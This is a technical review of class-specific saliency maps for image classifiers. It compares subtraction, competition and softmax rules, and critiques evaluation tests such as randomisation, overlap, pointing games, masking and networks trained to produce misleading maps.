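$$G^c_i = \begin{cases} H^c_i & \text{if } H^c_i > 0 \text{ and } H^c_i \ge H^j_i \text{ for all } j \\ H^c_i & \text{if } H^c_i < 0 \text{ and } H^c_i \le H^j_i \text{ for all } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

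A pixel can therefore stay in the map as the strongest support for the target or as the strongest opposition to it. For the bullmastiff, the rule removes the fur's score and leaves the other three unchanged.

Gupta and Arora think of a pixel's scores as votes for the different classes. The votes are comparable because, in a ReLU network without bias terms, the scores for each class add up across all pixels to its logit. This follows because the logit $f$ satisfies $f(\lambda x) = \lambda f(x)$ for any positive $\lambda$, and differentiating with respect to $\lambda$ at $\lambda = 1$ gives $x \cdot \nabla f(x) = f(x)$. VGG-19 does have bias terms, but Gupta and Arora found a roughly linear relationship between the sum and the logit on a randomly selected photo.

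A losing class has a lower logit, so an equally large vote makes up a larger share of it. The fur pixel supplies 69% of the boxer logit but only 50% of the bullmastiff logit, so Gupta and Arora would assign it to the boxer and omit it from the bullmastiff's map. Blackening the pixel would increase the bullmastiff's lead over the boxer from 0.15 to 0.20, but it would also halve the bullmastiff logit and cut its lead over the teapot from 0.50 to 0.10.

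The rule also doesn't account for how narrowly a class wins. The eye keeps its full 0.30 and remains the brightest pixel in the map, even though the boxer gets 0.25 from it. If the boxer's score on the fur fell from 0.45 to 0.39, the fur's value in the map would jump from 0 to 0.40.

Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023), in *A matter of attitude*, arrived at nearly the same rule by keeping the sign that an ordinary saliency map discards. Their positive map keeps only positive gradients, and their active map adds the requirement that the target's gradient be the highest of all classes. With $g^c_{ik}$ for the gradient at pixel $i$ and colour channel $k$, the two maps are

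$$P^c_i = \max_k \max\big(g^c_{ik}, 0\big), \qquad A^c_i = \max_k \begin{cases} g^c_{ik} & \text{if } g^c_{ik} = \max_j g^j_{ik} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Negative and inactive maps do the same for negative gradients, and the inactive map includes only pixels where the target class has the lowest gradient of all classes. In the example, the positive map shows the fur, eye and jowl, the active map shows the eye and jowl without the fur, and the inactive map shows only the spout.

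Multiplying every class's gradient by the same positive pixel value does not change the order of the gradients, so the active and inactive maps together contain the same pixels as competitive gradient×input. If a pixel value is negative, as can happen after subtracting the average training image, the order reverses and competitive gradient×input counts an inactive pixel as support for the target.

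### A softmax at every pixel

Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025) replace the all-or-nothing competition with a gradual one in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They attribute unspecific maps mainly to using a single logit as the target. The first version of their work, *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps* (March 2025), describes a procedure that works with many kinds of saliency map.

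1. Choose a set $K$ of classes to compare, and make a map for each.
2. At every pixel, apply a softmax to the classes' scores. This gives the target a share of the pixel,
$$M^c_i = \frac{e^{H^c_i/t}}{\sum_{k \in K} e^{H^k_i/t}}$$
where the temperature $t$ is 0.1. A lower temperature makes the competition harsher.
3. Multiply the target's score by its share, and set the pixel to zero unless the share exceeds an equal split by more than a threshold $\tau$, which is 0.01:
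$$V^c_i = \begin{cases} H^c_i\, M^c_i & \text{if } M^c_i - \frac{1}{|K|} > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For the eye, the bullmastiff's share is $e^{3}/(e^{3}+e^{2.5}+1)$, or 0.60, and the final value is 0.18. The table applies every rule to the same four pixels:

| Rule for "bullmastiff" | Fur | Eye | Jowl | Spout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain map | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Subtraction, boxer only | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 |
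| Subtraction, boxer and teapot | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Competitive gradient×input | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Positive gradients | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Active gradients | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Softmax, boxer only | 0 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Softmax, teapot only | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Softmax, boxer and teapot | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0 |

Only subtraction with the boxer as the sole rival makes the jowl the brightest pixel. The softmax rule can keep the fur even though the boxer has a higher score there, because the bullmastiff's share of 0.37 is still more than a third. Walter and colleagues see this as an advantage because it reveals features that related classes share. They claim that methods that subtract maps cannot do this, but the claim is too general, because subtraction also keeps the fur when the teapot is among the rivals.

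What the map means therefore depends on the set $K$. Walter and colleagues suggest choosing the classes by hand, taking the most probable classes plus the least probable one, or comparing only the most and least probable. In the example, the last option compares the bullmastiff with the teapot and reproduces the positive part of the plain map almost exactly. The resulting map shows what makes the photo look like a dog, but little of what distinguishes its breed.

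Large sets cause a different problem. Suppose $K$ contains 1,000 classes, and the 997 additional ones score zero everywhere. The bullmastiff's share of the jowl drops to 0.0073. This is 0.0063 above an equal split, which is less than the threshold of 0.01, so the rule deletes the jowl but keeps the fur and the eye. The project page for *Now you see me!* gives a threshold of 0.005 instead, which the jowl would narrowly pass.

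The scale of the maps also matters, because the temperature is fixed and the code on the project page applies the softmax to the maps without rescaling them. In the example, the fur would disappear if all scores were ten times as large, and every pixel would disappear if they were a hundredth as large. Maps from different saliency methods can differ this much in scale, so the same temperature may make the classes compete strongly with one method and hardly at all with another.

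Adding the same amount to every class's score at a pixel doesn't change any class's share of that pixel, but it does change the final value, because the rule multiplies the share by the target's raw score. For example, adding 1 to every class's score on the eye leaves the bullmastiff's share at 0.60 but raises the eye's final value from 0.18 to 0.78. With subtraction, the final value would stay the same.

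### The randomisation test

Gupta and Arora designed their rule to pass a test from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018). The test compares a trained network's map with the map for the same photo and class after replacing the trained weights with random numbers. The tester can randomise one layer at a time or work down from the output until no trained weights remain. If the maps stay similar, they cannot depend much on what the network learned, and the method fails the test. A second test compares the trained network's maps with those of a network trained on photos with shuffled labels.

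Gradient×input tends to fail because the input is part of the map. Even if the gradient is pure noise, multiplying it by a photo of a bird gives something that looks like a bird. With competition among $k$ classes, each class in a random network is equally likely to have the highest score at a pixel, so Gupta and Arora conclude that the target's map is set to zero there with probability $1 - 1/k$. Their rule also keeps pixels where the target has the lowest negative score, so a better estimate for many classes is $1 - 2/k$. With 1,000 classes, about 99.8% of the map should be blank.

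The experiments are consistent with this. On VGG-19, the plain map still showed the bird whichever layer Gupta and Arora randomised, but the competitive map was almost blank when they randomised any layer, even the last one alone. They also applied competition to relevance propagation on VGG-16, which made the bird's outline much fainter after randomisation. (They call this version CLRP, but it differs from the contrastive method of Gu, Yang and Tresp.) For the companion test, they trained AlexNet on handwritten digits with shuffled labels to more than 98% accuracy. A "3" remained visible in the plain map but not in the competitive one.

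These results are example pictures without similarity scores. They are also weaker evidence of quality than they seem, because the near-blank maps on ImageNet are largely due to the number of classes. A rule that deletes most pixels when the classes' scores are random could still keep the wrong pixels when the network is trained.

Gupta and Arora offer a reason why competition doesn't also empty a trained network's map. The scores must add up to the logit, and the predicted class's logit is often two to four times as high as the others, so the gradient and the photo must be correlated. For vectors of length 1, they report an inner product of 0.1 to 0.2 for the predicted class, compared with about 0.01 for independent random vectors with 10,000 entries.

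In their simplified model, the target and one rival class share half of the important pixels, where the inner product of the two classes' gradients is one half. That half of the photo then contributes twice as much to the target as to the rival. In simulations, a substantial part of the target's score remained in both halves, so competition in this model weakens shared features without removing them. But the model has only one rival, while on ImageNet the target must beat 999 other classes at each pixel, including classes to which the network gives almost no probability.

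They add that two classes may rarely compete for the same pixels. If most of each class's score comes from a fifth of the photo, and the two regions are independent, they overlap on only 4% of it. Independence is a reasonable assumption for a dog and a teapot, but for two breeds of dog, most of both scores would come from the same dog.

Walter and colleagues repeated the randomisation test quantitatively on 10,000 ImageNet photos. They randomised each network from the output down and measured the correlation between the maps before and after. Competition lowered the correlation for all five saliency methods tested, most clearly for guided backpropagation and gradient×input. They compared each method only with its own competitive version, because randomisation can preserve the scale of a network's activations and make comparisons between methods misleading. A lower correlation shows only that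 the map is more sensitive to the weights, since a mask that changed erratically would also lower it.

### Does competition add anything to the sign?

Llorente and colleagues tested their maps by blackening pixels, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and recording how often the network kept its original prediction. They used CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, where a lower value means that the map found pixels that mattered more:

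| Dataset and network | Absolute gradients | Positive gradients | Active gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Imagenette, small network | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Imagenette, ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Imagenette, pre-trained ResNet-18 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette, pre-trained ConvNeXt | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

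Keeping the sign helps in every case, and comparing the classes never helps further. With pixels replaced by white instead of black, inactive maps beat negative maps on only one of the six networks. It is unsurprising that the sign helps when every change goes in one direction, towards black or towards white.

However, the comparison somewhat disadvantages the active maps. Only about half of their pixels have non-zero scores, compared with about 80% for positive maps, and the curve stops falling once those pixels are all blackened. The test also records only whether the prediction changes, not which class replaces it. Blackening shared fur can change "bullmastiff" to "teapot", and this counts the same as blackening the jowl and getting "boxer". Finally, the ten Imagenette classes are so different that a map has few closely related classes to exclude.

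### Results on grids and ordinary photos

*Hidden in Plain Sight* reports that class competition improves performance by up to a factor of two across 18 saliency methods and seven network architectures. The benchmarks include the randomisation test and the grid pointing game, in which photos of different classes form a 2-by-2 grid and a map should highlight the quadrant that contains its class. The paper's ICML summary attributes the improvement to comparing patterns across classes, which separates regions important for one class from regions important to the network in general.

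The March 2025 version gives detailed results for five saliency methods and six architectures. Walter and colleagues made 12,500 grids from ImageNet's validation photos and also used COCO. The table gives the share of each map's positive total that fell in the correct quadrant or on the correct object, without and with competition:

| Saliency method | Grids, ResNet-50 | Grids, vision transformer | COCO, ResNet-50 |
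|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.40 → 0.43 | 0.15 → 0.18 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.35 → 0.89 | 0.27 → 0.54 | 0.15 → 0.22 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.75 → 0.92 | 0.38 → 0.49 | 0.20 → 0.26 |
| Gradient×input | 0.40 → 0.56 | 0.33 → 0.45 | 0.12 → 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.42 → 0.58 | 0.36 → 0.50 | 0.13 → 0.15 |

A map spread evenly over the grid would score 0.25. Plain guided backpropagation scores not far above that on ResNet-50, which fits Gu and colleagues' view that it cannot tell classes apart. Its jump to 0.89 suggests that its maps differ slightly between classes and that the softmax amplifies these differences enough to locate the right photo.

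However, the grid test gives the competitive maps an advantage. Walter and colleagues set $K$ to the four classes in the grid, so the method is told which classes are present and can delete every region that supports another of them more strongly. Plain maps do not have this information. A user with an unlabelled photo would have to guess the classes, so the gains might be smaller than on grids. The four photos are also chosen at random, so a grid rarely contains two similar breeds.

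The gains on COCO are small, and on DenseNet-121 the share of Grad-CAM's map that fell on the object dropped from 0.12 to 0.10. Competitive maps also tend to cover less of the target region. On the ResNet-50 grids, the fraction of the correct quadrant that Grad-CAM highlighted fell from 0.98 to 0.86. Lower coverage isn't a fault in a map meant to show distinctive details, since a quadrant also contains background.

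The results were less favourable on an insertion test. Walter and colleagues blurred 1,000 photos, restored the highest-scoring pixels first, and measured how quickly the network's accuracy recovered. On ResNet-50, competition raised every method's score by 0.01 or 0.02. On the vision transformer, it lowered the scores of three of the five methods, and on ConvNeXt it lowered guided Grad-CAM's from 0.81 to 0.53. They explain that maps score higher on this test when they show the whole object, while their maps may show only the handle of a coffee mug. This is plausible, but it also means that the network often needs the evidence that competition removes, so the map would mislead anyone who took it for a complete account of the prediction.

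Walter and colleagues' best evidence that the maps can separate classes comes from removing the pixels that a map highlights. In a photo with a zebra and a bison, the network gave "zebra" a probability of 1.00. Removing the pixels highlighted by the plain guided backpropagation map for "bison" reduced this to 0.00, so that map had evidently covered the zebra as well. With the competitive "bison" map, the probability of "zebra" stayed at 0.97. In a photo of a cougar, removing the pixels highlighted by the plain "lynx" map reduced the probability of "cougar" from 0.99 to 0.00, while using the competitive map reduced it to 0.88. The cougar example is more relevant because position could not separate the two classes. Walter and colleagues show only three photos of this kind and give no average over a larger set.

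### One backward pass per class

All these methods need a map for every class they compare. Subtracting gradients at the output takes a single backward pass, but choosing the highest score or applying a softmax at each pixel requires the finished maps. For gradient×input on ImageNet, that means 1,000 backward passes per photo. Piland and colleagues measured 50 milliseconds for one Grad-CAM map. At that speed, making 1,000 maps one after another would take 50 seconds.

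Integrated gradients multiply the computation again. Walter and colleagues used 50 steps per map, so comparing all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take 50,000 gradient calculations, while comparing the four classes in a grid takes 200. Restricting the comparison to a few likely classes makes the method practical, but a feature that the target shares with an omitted class can stay in the map.

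## Testing whether a saliency map is specific to its class

Subtracting competing classes can change a map a great deal without making it more accurate. To test whether a map is specific to its class, researchers compare it with the map for another class, ask people what it shows, or check whether it highlights the right object when the photo also contains an object from another class. They also mask part of the photo and have the network classify the rest. A map can pass any of these tests for reasons other than specificity.

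### Overlap between the maps for two classes

Early comparisons used the two extremes of the network's ranking. *There and Back Again* (2020) correlated the VGG16 maps for the most and least probable classes on 1,000 ImageNet photos. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) writes the measure as

$$CS = \mathrm{sim}(E_{c_{\max}}, E_{c_{\min}})$$

where $E_c$ is the map for class $c$ and sim is a similarity measure such as the Pearson correlation. The least probable class is almost certainly absent from the photo, so its map should look nothing like the map for the top class. This is an easy test. A method that gives "bullmastiff" and "boxer" the same map can still pass if its map for "teapot" looks different.

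Williamson and colleagues made the test harder by comparing the two leading classes:

1. Pick 1,000 validation photos at random and keep those that the network classifies correctly.
2. Make one map for the most probable class and one for the runner-up.
3. Mark the 5% of pixels with the highest scores in each map.
4. Compute the share of marked pixels that the two maps have in common.
5. Use a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether this overlap is typically below 50%.

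A p-value below 0.05 counts as a pass, and a p-value near 1 means that the overlap was mostly above 50%. They tested CASE, their own method, which projects out the gradients of commonly confused classes, and five older kinds of class activation map. Two of these have not come up before. Ablation-CAM weights each feature map by how much the class score falls without it, and LayerCAM weights every cell by its own positive gradient. The table gives the p-values on ImageNet:

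| Method | ConvNeXt | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-201, last convolution | DenseNet-201, last normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.8734 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.0179 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

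CASE is the only method that passes everywhere. Grad-CAM passes only on DenseNet, and only at one of the two layers. The p-values do not measure how large the differences are, because with hundreds of photos a median overlap of 45% could produce the same tiny p-value as a median of 5%. Williamson and colleagues also report results on CIFAR-100, but only for DenseNet. They trained that network from five random starts, and every method passed each time.

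They attribute DenseNet's good results to its last convolution, where fewer than 20 channels are active for a typical class, compared with several hundred in the other networks. But this layer outputs only 32 of the 1,920 channels that DenseNet-201's classifier uses. A map made there shows only a small part of the evidence for each class, so the maps for two classes can easily differ even if the rest of their evidence is the same. At the normalisation layer, which passes on all 1,920 channels, four of the five older methods fail.

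### Why low overlap is not enough

Two maps of random numbers share on average only 5% of their top pixels, so they would pass this test easily, but they fail a localisation test. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* extended the pointing game from a map's single highest point to all its relevant points, because always pointing at the centre of an ImageNet photo did surprisingly well. Random maps had an accuracy close to zero when Iwana and colleagues included them in this stricter game.

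A method can also pass a specificity test by producing blank maps. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) measured the distance between maps for two classes made with Deep Taylor decomposition, a form of relevance propagation. The two maps were practically identical on some photos, and where the distance was large, it was only because one class had a negative logit and its map was zero everywhere. Score-CAM passed the overlap test on ResNet, although Williamson and colleagues describe its maps there as often visually identical or absent. Blank maps may have helped it pass, since the choice of a blank map's "top 5%" is arbitrary.

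The overlap can also be low because a peak has moved slightly. A class activation map from DenseNet has 7 by 7 cells, so 5% of its area is about two and a half cells. Two maps that both cover the whole dog can have no top pixels in common if one peaks on the muzzle and the other on the ear.

For CASE there is a further reason to expect low overlap. Let $a$ and $b$ be the gradients of the two leading classes, scaled to length 1, with cosine similarity $c$. If each class is the other's only rival, projection leaves $a - cb$ and $b - ca$. Their inner product is $-c(1-c^2)$ and each has the squared length $1-c^2$, so

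$$\cos(a - cb,\; b - ca) = \frac{-c(1-c^2)}{1-c^2} = -c$$

Projection therefore reverses the sign of the similarity. In the toy classifier from the earlier sections, the gradients of A and B have a cosine of 0.69 before projection and −0.69 after it. Classes that were more alike end up with more opposed maps, whether or not the remaining features matter to the network. In practice CASE uses three rivals from the confusion matrix, which may not include the runner-up on a given photo, so the reversal is not exact. But low overlap largely follows from the algebra, so it is little evidence that the maps are accurate.

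*Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), which evaluates maps for time series, makes the general point that class sensitivity is not strictly related to how well a map captures a model's behaviour. An unfaithful method can introduce its own bias into the score. High overlap between the maps for two classes is not always a fault either, since a model's scores for bullmastiff and boxer may depend on the same pixels of one dog.

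A useful control would be comparing maps for the same class on slightly shifted copies of a photo, after realigning the maps. They should overlap strongly. Random maps and methods that magnify noise would fail this check. The randomisation test described in the previous section is another control, which shows whether the map depends on what the network learned.

### Asking people which object a map depicts

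In their original work on Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues used human judges to test specificity. They took photos from PASCAL VOC 2007 that contained exactly two labelled categories, and made a separate map for each category with VGG-16 and AlexNet. They showed the maps to 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked which of the two categories each map depicted. The study applied four methods to 90 image-category pairs, which gave 360 maps, and collected nine ratings for each map.

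Workers chose the right category for 44.44% of the maps from guided backpropagation and 53.33% of those from deconvolution, an older method that also produces detailed maps. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, and equally often when deconvolution was combined with Grad-CAM.

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and so would a method that produced the same map for both categories, because a worker who gave the same answer twice would be right once and wrong once. The guided backpropagation result is therefore about what we would expect from maps that barely change with the class. Workers did better with Guided Grad-CAM but still misjudged almost two fifths of its maps.

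The study is now mainly of historical interest because its networks are old and it did not include a method that subtracts rival classes. The two categories were also different kinds of object in different parts of the photo, so a map could succeed by covering the right object. Showing people a map of one dog and asking them to choose between "bullmastiff" and "boxer" would test whether the map shows the features that distinguish the two breeds.

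### Pointing to the target when a rival is present

Localisation tests compare a map with a box or outline around the object instead of relying on a human judge. Zhang and colleagues' pointing game is the best known, and its result depends heavily on which photos it includes. Cheng, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *TSGB*, ran it on PASCAL VOC 2007 with VGG16. The plain gradient scored 76.0% and Grad-CAM 86.6%. CNN Fixation scored 74.5%, although they found that it produced almost the same map for every target in a photo. Many of the photos contain a single class, and on those a map only has to highlight the object.

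The harder subset of the game, with small targets and a second class present, excludes such photos. In *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019), excitation backpropagation scored 77.1% on the standard set and 56.6% on the harder subset. Enlarging the photos by half raised these scores to 84.0% and 67.5%. The gain of about 11 points on the harder subset is nearly as large as the gain Zhang and colleagues got from contrast with the same kind of network. A better score can therefore come from finer resolution as well as greater specificity.

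The grid pointing game from the previous section guarantees that rival classes are present. A map's score is the share of its total positive attribution that falls in the target class's cell. Gairola and colleagues used 500 grids of 3 by 3 photos, so a uniform map would score 0.11. They built the grids from the photos that each network classified correctly with the highest confidence.

High confidence on the separate photos is supposed to ensure that no cell contains evidence for another cell's class. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) shows a grid with two breeds of dog where this fails, because the dog in the lower right also affects the logit for the upper-left dog's breed. A map that highlights both dogs loses points even though it may describe the network correctly. One of the grids in *Greedy PIG* (2023)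 contains a schipperke, an otterhound, a Cardigan corgi and a sea snake. A perfect score on such a grid would require the network itself not to use the features that the three dogs share.

Rao and colleagues therefore designed a version called DiFull, in which they know what each logit can depend on. They pass the photos through the convolutional layers separately and attach a separate classification head to each cell, so no pixel outside a cell can affect that cell's logits. They also put two photos of the same class in opposite corners. If a map for one corner highlights the other, it marks features that look like the class but that the network did not use for this logit. Grad-CAM does this with a butterfly in one of their examples.

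DiFull suits maps of a single logit. A contrastive map subtracts a rival class's logit, which in DiFull depends on a different cell. The map may correctly mark evidence against the rival in that cell, but DiFull would score this as an error. To compare contrastive and plain maps, the test would need to accept marks in both cells.

Comparisons between methods also have to use maps computed at the same layer. Grad-CAM normally explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, while pixel gradients cover the whole network. When Rao and colleagues computed the maps at the same layers, some of the apparent differences between methods disappeared.

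### Classifying a masked photo

Masking the photo can test whether the highlighted region matters to the network. If it does, the network should still recognise the target class from that region alone, and should give the class a lower probability when the region is hidden.

Williamson and colleagues removed the top 5% of pixels and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. The table gives the average drop:

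| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.1919 | 0.1131 | 0.1360 | 0.1328 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.1872 | 0.1244 | 0.1395 | 0.1020 |
| Score-CAM | 0.2059 | 0.1248 | 0.1349 | 0.1473 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.1696 | 0.1140 | 0.1339 | 0.1354 |
| LayerCAM | 0.1686 | 0.1248 | 0.1405 | 0.1539 |
| CASE | 0.2052 | 0.1163 | 0.1411 | 0.1317 |

On DenseNet and ResNet, none of the older methods differs significantly from CASE. On ConvNeXt, CASE does significantly better than Ablation-CAM and LayerCAM. On VGG, LayerCAM and Score-CAM do significantly better than CASE. Williamson and colleagues say Grad-CAM++ also does significantly better than CASE on VGG, but in their table its drop is smaller than CASE's.

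The large advantage seen in the overlap test almost disappears here. Williamson and colleagues explain that removing features shared by several classes can lower the network's confidence more than removing a distinctive detail. This is plausible, but it means the test cannot show whether the removed features were distinctive. The average does not distinguish a drop from "bullmastiff" to "boxer" from a drop to "sofa". They also give no figure for masking a random 5% of the photo, so it is unclear how much of each drop any mask of that size would cause.

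Other results also show little agreement between the tests. Cheng and colleagues removed pixels step by step and averaged the target class's remaining probability, so a lower score is better. Excitation backpropagation, which they describe in its contrastive form, scored 0.503, while the other five methods scored between 0.156 and 0.193. Yet in their pointing game with VGG16, it scored 80.0%, better than the plain gradient's 76.0%. Selvaraju and colleagues instead covered small patches of 2,510 photos and compared the resulting changes in the network's score with the maps. The rank correlations were all weak, at 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.220 for contrastive excitation backpropagation and 0.168 for guided backpropagation.

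A masked photo is unlike anything in the training data. A black patch adds sharp edges and a large dark area, and the network may lose confidence because of these rather than because of what the patch hides. Rao and colleagues point out that a removed patch can also still influence the decision through its shape and location. If a map outlines a dog exactly, blackening the dog leaves a dog-shaped hole, which may still suggest a dog to the network. Blurring softens the edges but keeps the colours, so it is safer to test with several kinds of mask. Training the network on masked photos would make them familiar, but the result would then apply to a different network.

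Keeping only the highlighted region creates even stranger inputs. *Greedy PIG* shows a photo of a tabby cat from which only the 15,000 highest-scoring features remain. The network gave "tabby" a probability of 0.00003 when integrated gradients scored the features, and 0.9973 when the paper's own adaptive variant did. The difference is large, but it comes from one photo. A method that can choose scattered pixels might also find a combination that gets a high "tabby" score without showing a cat, like the fooling images in an earlier section. Testing the same pixels on a second network could help check for this.

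The other difficulty is that hiding a rival class can raise the target's probability. Suppose a photo shows a bullmastiff and a teapot on a sofa, and the network gives bullmastiff, teapot and sofa the logits 3, 4 and 0. The bullmastiff probability is 0.27. A poor map marks only a patch of the dog's fur, and with everything else masked the logits become 1, −2 and 0. The bullmastiff probability rises to 0.71, so the map seems to mark good evidence. But the probability rose only because the mask hid the teapot, and the bullmastiff's lead over the sofa fell from 3 to 1.

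The same effect appears in Wang and Wang's albatross photo, where blurring the negative regions of the contrastive map raised the albatross probability from 0.221 to 0.835. Before the blurring, northern fulmar had a probability of 0.731. If the fulmar had dropped out of the softmax and nothing else had changed, the albatross probability would have been $0.221/(1-0.731)$, or 0.82. Nearly the whole increase therefore came from the loss of the fulmar, and the albatross hardly gained on any other class. This is a good result for a map of "albatross rather than fulmar", but weak evidence that the remaining regions identify an albatross among all birds. Reporting the target's lead over several classes, including some that the map did not subtract, would distinguish between these two kinds of specificity.

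### Networks trained to mislead

A different kind of test changes the network and leaves the photo alone. Lerma and Lucas did this by hand when they added the same term to every logit. Piland and colleagues got a similar effect through training, in three steps:

1. Draw a false map that is bright around the edges of the image and dark in the middle. For DenseNet, 28 of the map's 49 cells are bright, which makes it about as spread out as maps from some real networks.
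2. Train the network for one more pass through the data, and reward it both for correct classification and for producing maps close to the false one.
3. Make maps for 5,000 ImageNet photos before and after this training, rescale them to the range from 0 to 1, and compute the mean squared difference.

Piland and colleagues also trained networks to tell real irises from six kinds of abnormal or fake ones. Networks trained with the false map scored 0.977 and those trained with maps drawn from human annotations scored 0.972, so the manipulation did not harm performance. They do not give the accuracy of the manipulated ImageNet networks.

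The table shows how far the maps moved on ImageNet, where a lower value means more resistance. The labels mean, maximum and LSE refer to DiffGradCAM's three baselines:

| Method | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.1019 | 0.2318 | 0.2549 | 0.1109 |
| DiffGradCAM, mean | 0.0460 | 0.0567 | 0.0402 | 0.1153 |
| DiffGradCAM, maximum | 0.1200 | 0.0914 | 0.1237 | 0.0860 |
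| DiffGradCAM, LSE | 0.1050 | 0.0804 | 0.1133 | 0.0810 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.0299 | 0.0629 | 0.0351 | 0.1477 |
| DiffGradCAM++, mean | 0.0277 | 0.0519 | 0.0361 | 0.1442 |

The mean version resists well on three networks, and on unaltered networks it gives the same maps as Grad-CAM. If the Grad-CAM map changes a lot and the mean version's map changes little, the training has probably added much the same gradient to every logit. This is the easiest way to fool a logit map, because adding the same amount to every logit does not change the softmax output or the classification loss. On ConvNeXt both maps changed by the same amount, so the training must have altered that network in another way.

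But a contrast with close rivals did not give consistent protection. On DenseNet, the maximum and LSE versions moved slightly more than Grad-CAM. These versions cancel any term common to all logits, but they also depend on which rivals are strongest, which further training can change. Piland and colleagues did not include a control with an ordinary pass of training without the false map, which would show how much of the movement is normal drift.

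Plain Grad-CAM++ resisted the network alterations about as well as the best contrastive versions on three networks, although it subtracts nothing. Its maps may simply be hard to change. On unaltered versions of those three networks, switching from the target logit to one of the contrastive targets changed Grad-CAM++ maps by less than 0.01, compared with 0.06 to 0.09 for Grad-CAM with the maximum or LSE. Resistance in this test is not evidence that a map is specific to its class, because a method that always drew the same blob in the centre would get a perfect score of zero.

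The attack targeted ordinary saliency maps. An attacker who knew that an inspector used DiffGradCAM could instead train against the difference of logits, and the experiment does not show how well DiffGradCAM would withstand this.

Piland and colleagues seem too quick to reject masking tests. They argue that these tests do not fit this setting because masking measures sensitivity to changed pixels, while their concern is manipulated activations. But if a manipulated network still recognises dogs by their heads, masking the bright border of its map should barely affect the prediction, and masking the head should affect it a lot. An inspector could then tell that the map is misleading, even without the original network for comparison.

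### Whether contrastive maps win by design

Contrastive methods do best on measures that reward differences between classes. Subtracting only the strongest rival makes the maps for the top two classes exact opposites, so their positive regions cannot overlap. Wang and Wang scored their maps by the relative probability of two classes, and *Finer-CAM* chose its settings by how much more the target's probability fell than a similar class's. When Williamson and colleagues measured only the drop for the predicted class, the contrastive method had no consistent advantage.

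Piland and colleagues reply that the prediction is itself a comparison between classes. Their argument rests on the same shift invariance that Srinivas and Fleuret used against logit gradients. A measure that ignores the competing classes is therefore not neutral, because it may give a map a high score for describing something that has no effect on the decision.

Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photo of a dog and a cat so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" about $10^{-20}$. The Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still covered the dog. They count this as robustness, and it would be a hit in a pointing game. But locating the dog does not explain why the network predicted "airliner".

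The reply justifies including rivals in a test, but not using the same rival both to build the map and to score it. In the toy classifier, a step of length 1 along the gradient of A minus B raises A's lead over B by 2.83, compared with 1.11 for the raw gradient of A. But the raw gradient does better against C, which the subtraction left out, raising A's lead by 3.61 compared with 2.12 for the contrastive gradient. Because a contrastive map can fail a test against rivals that were not subtracted, passing one would be informative.
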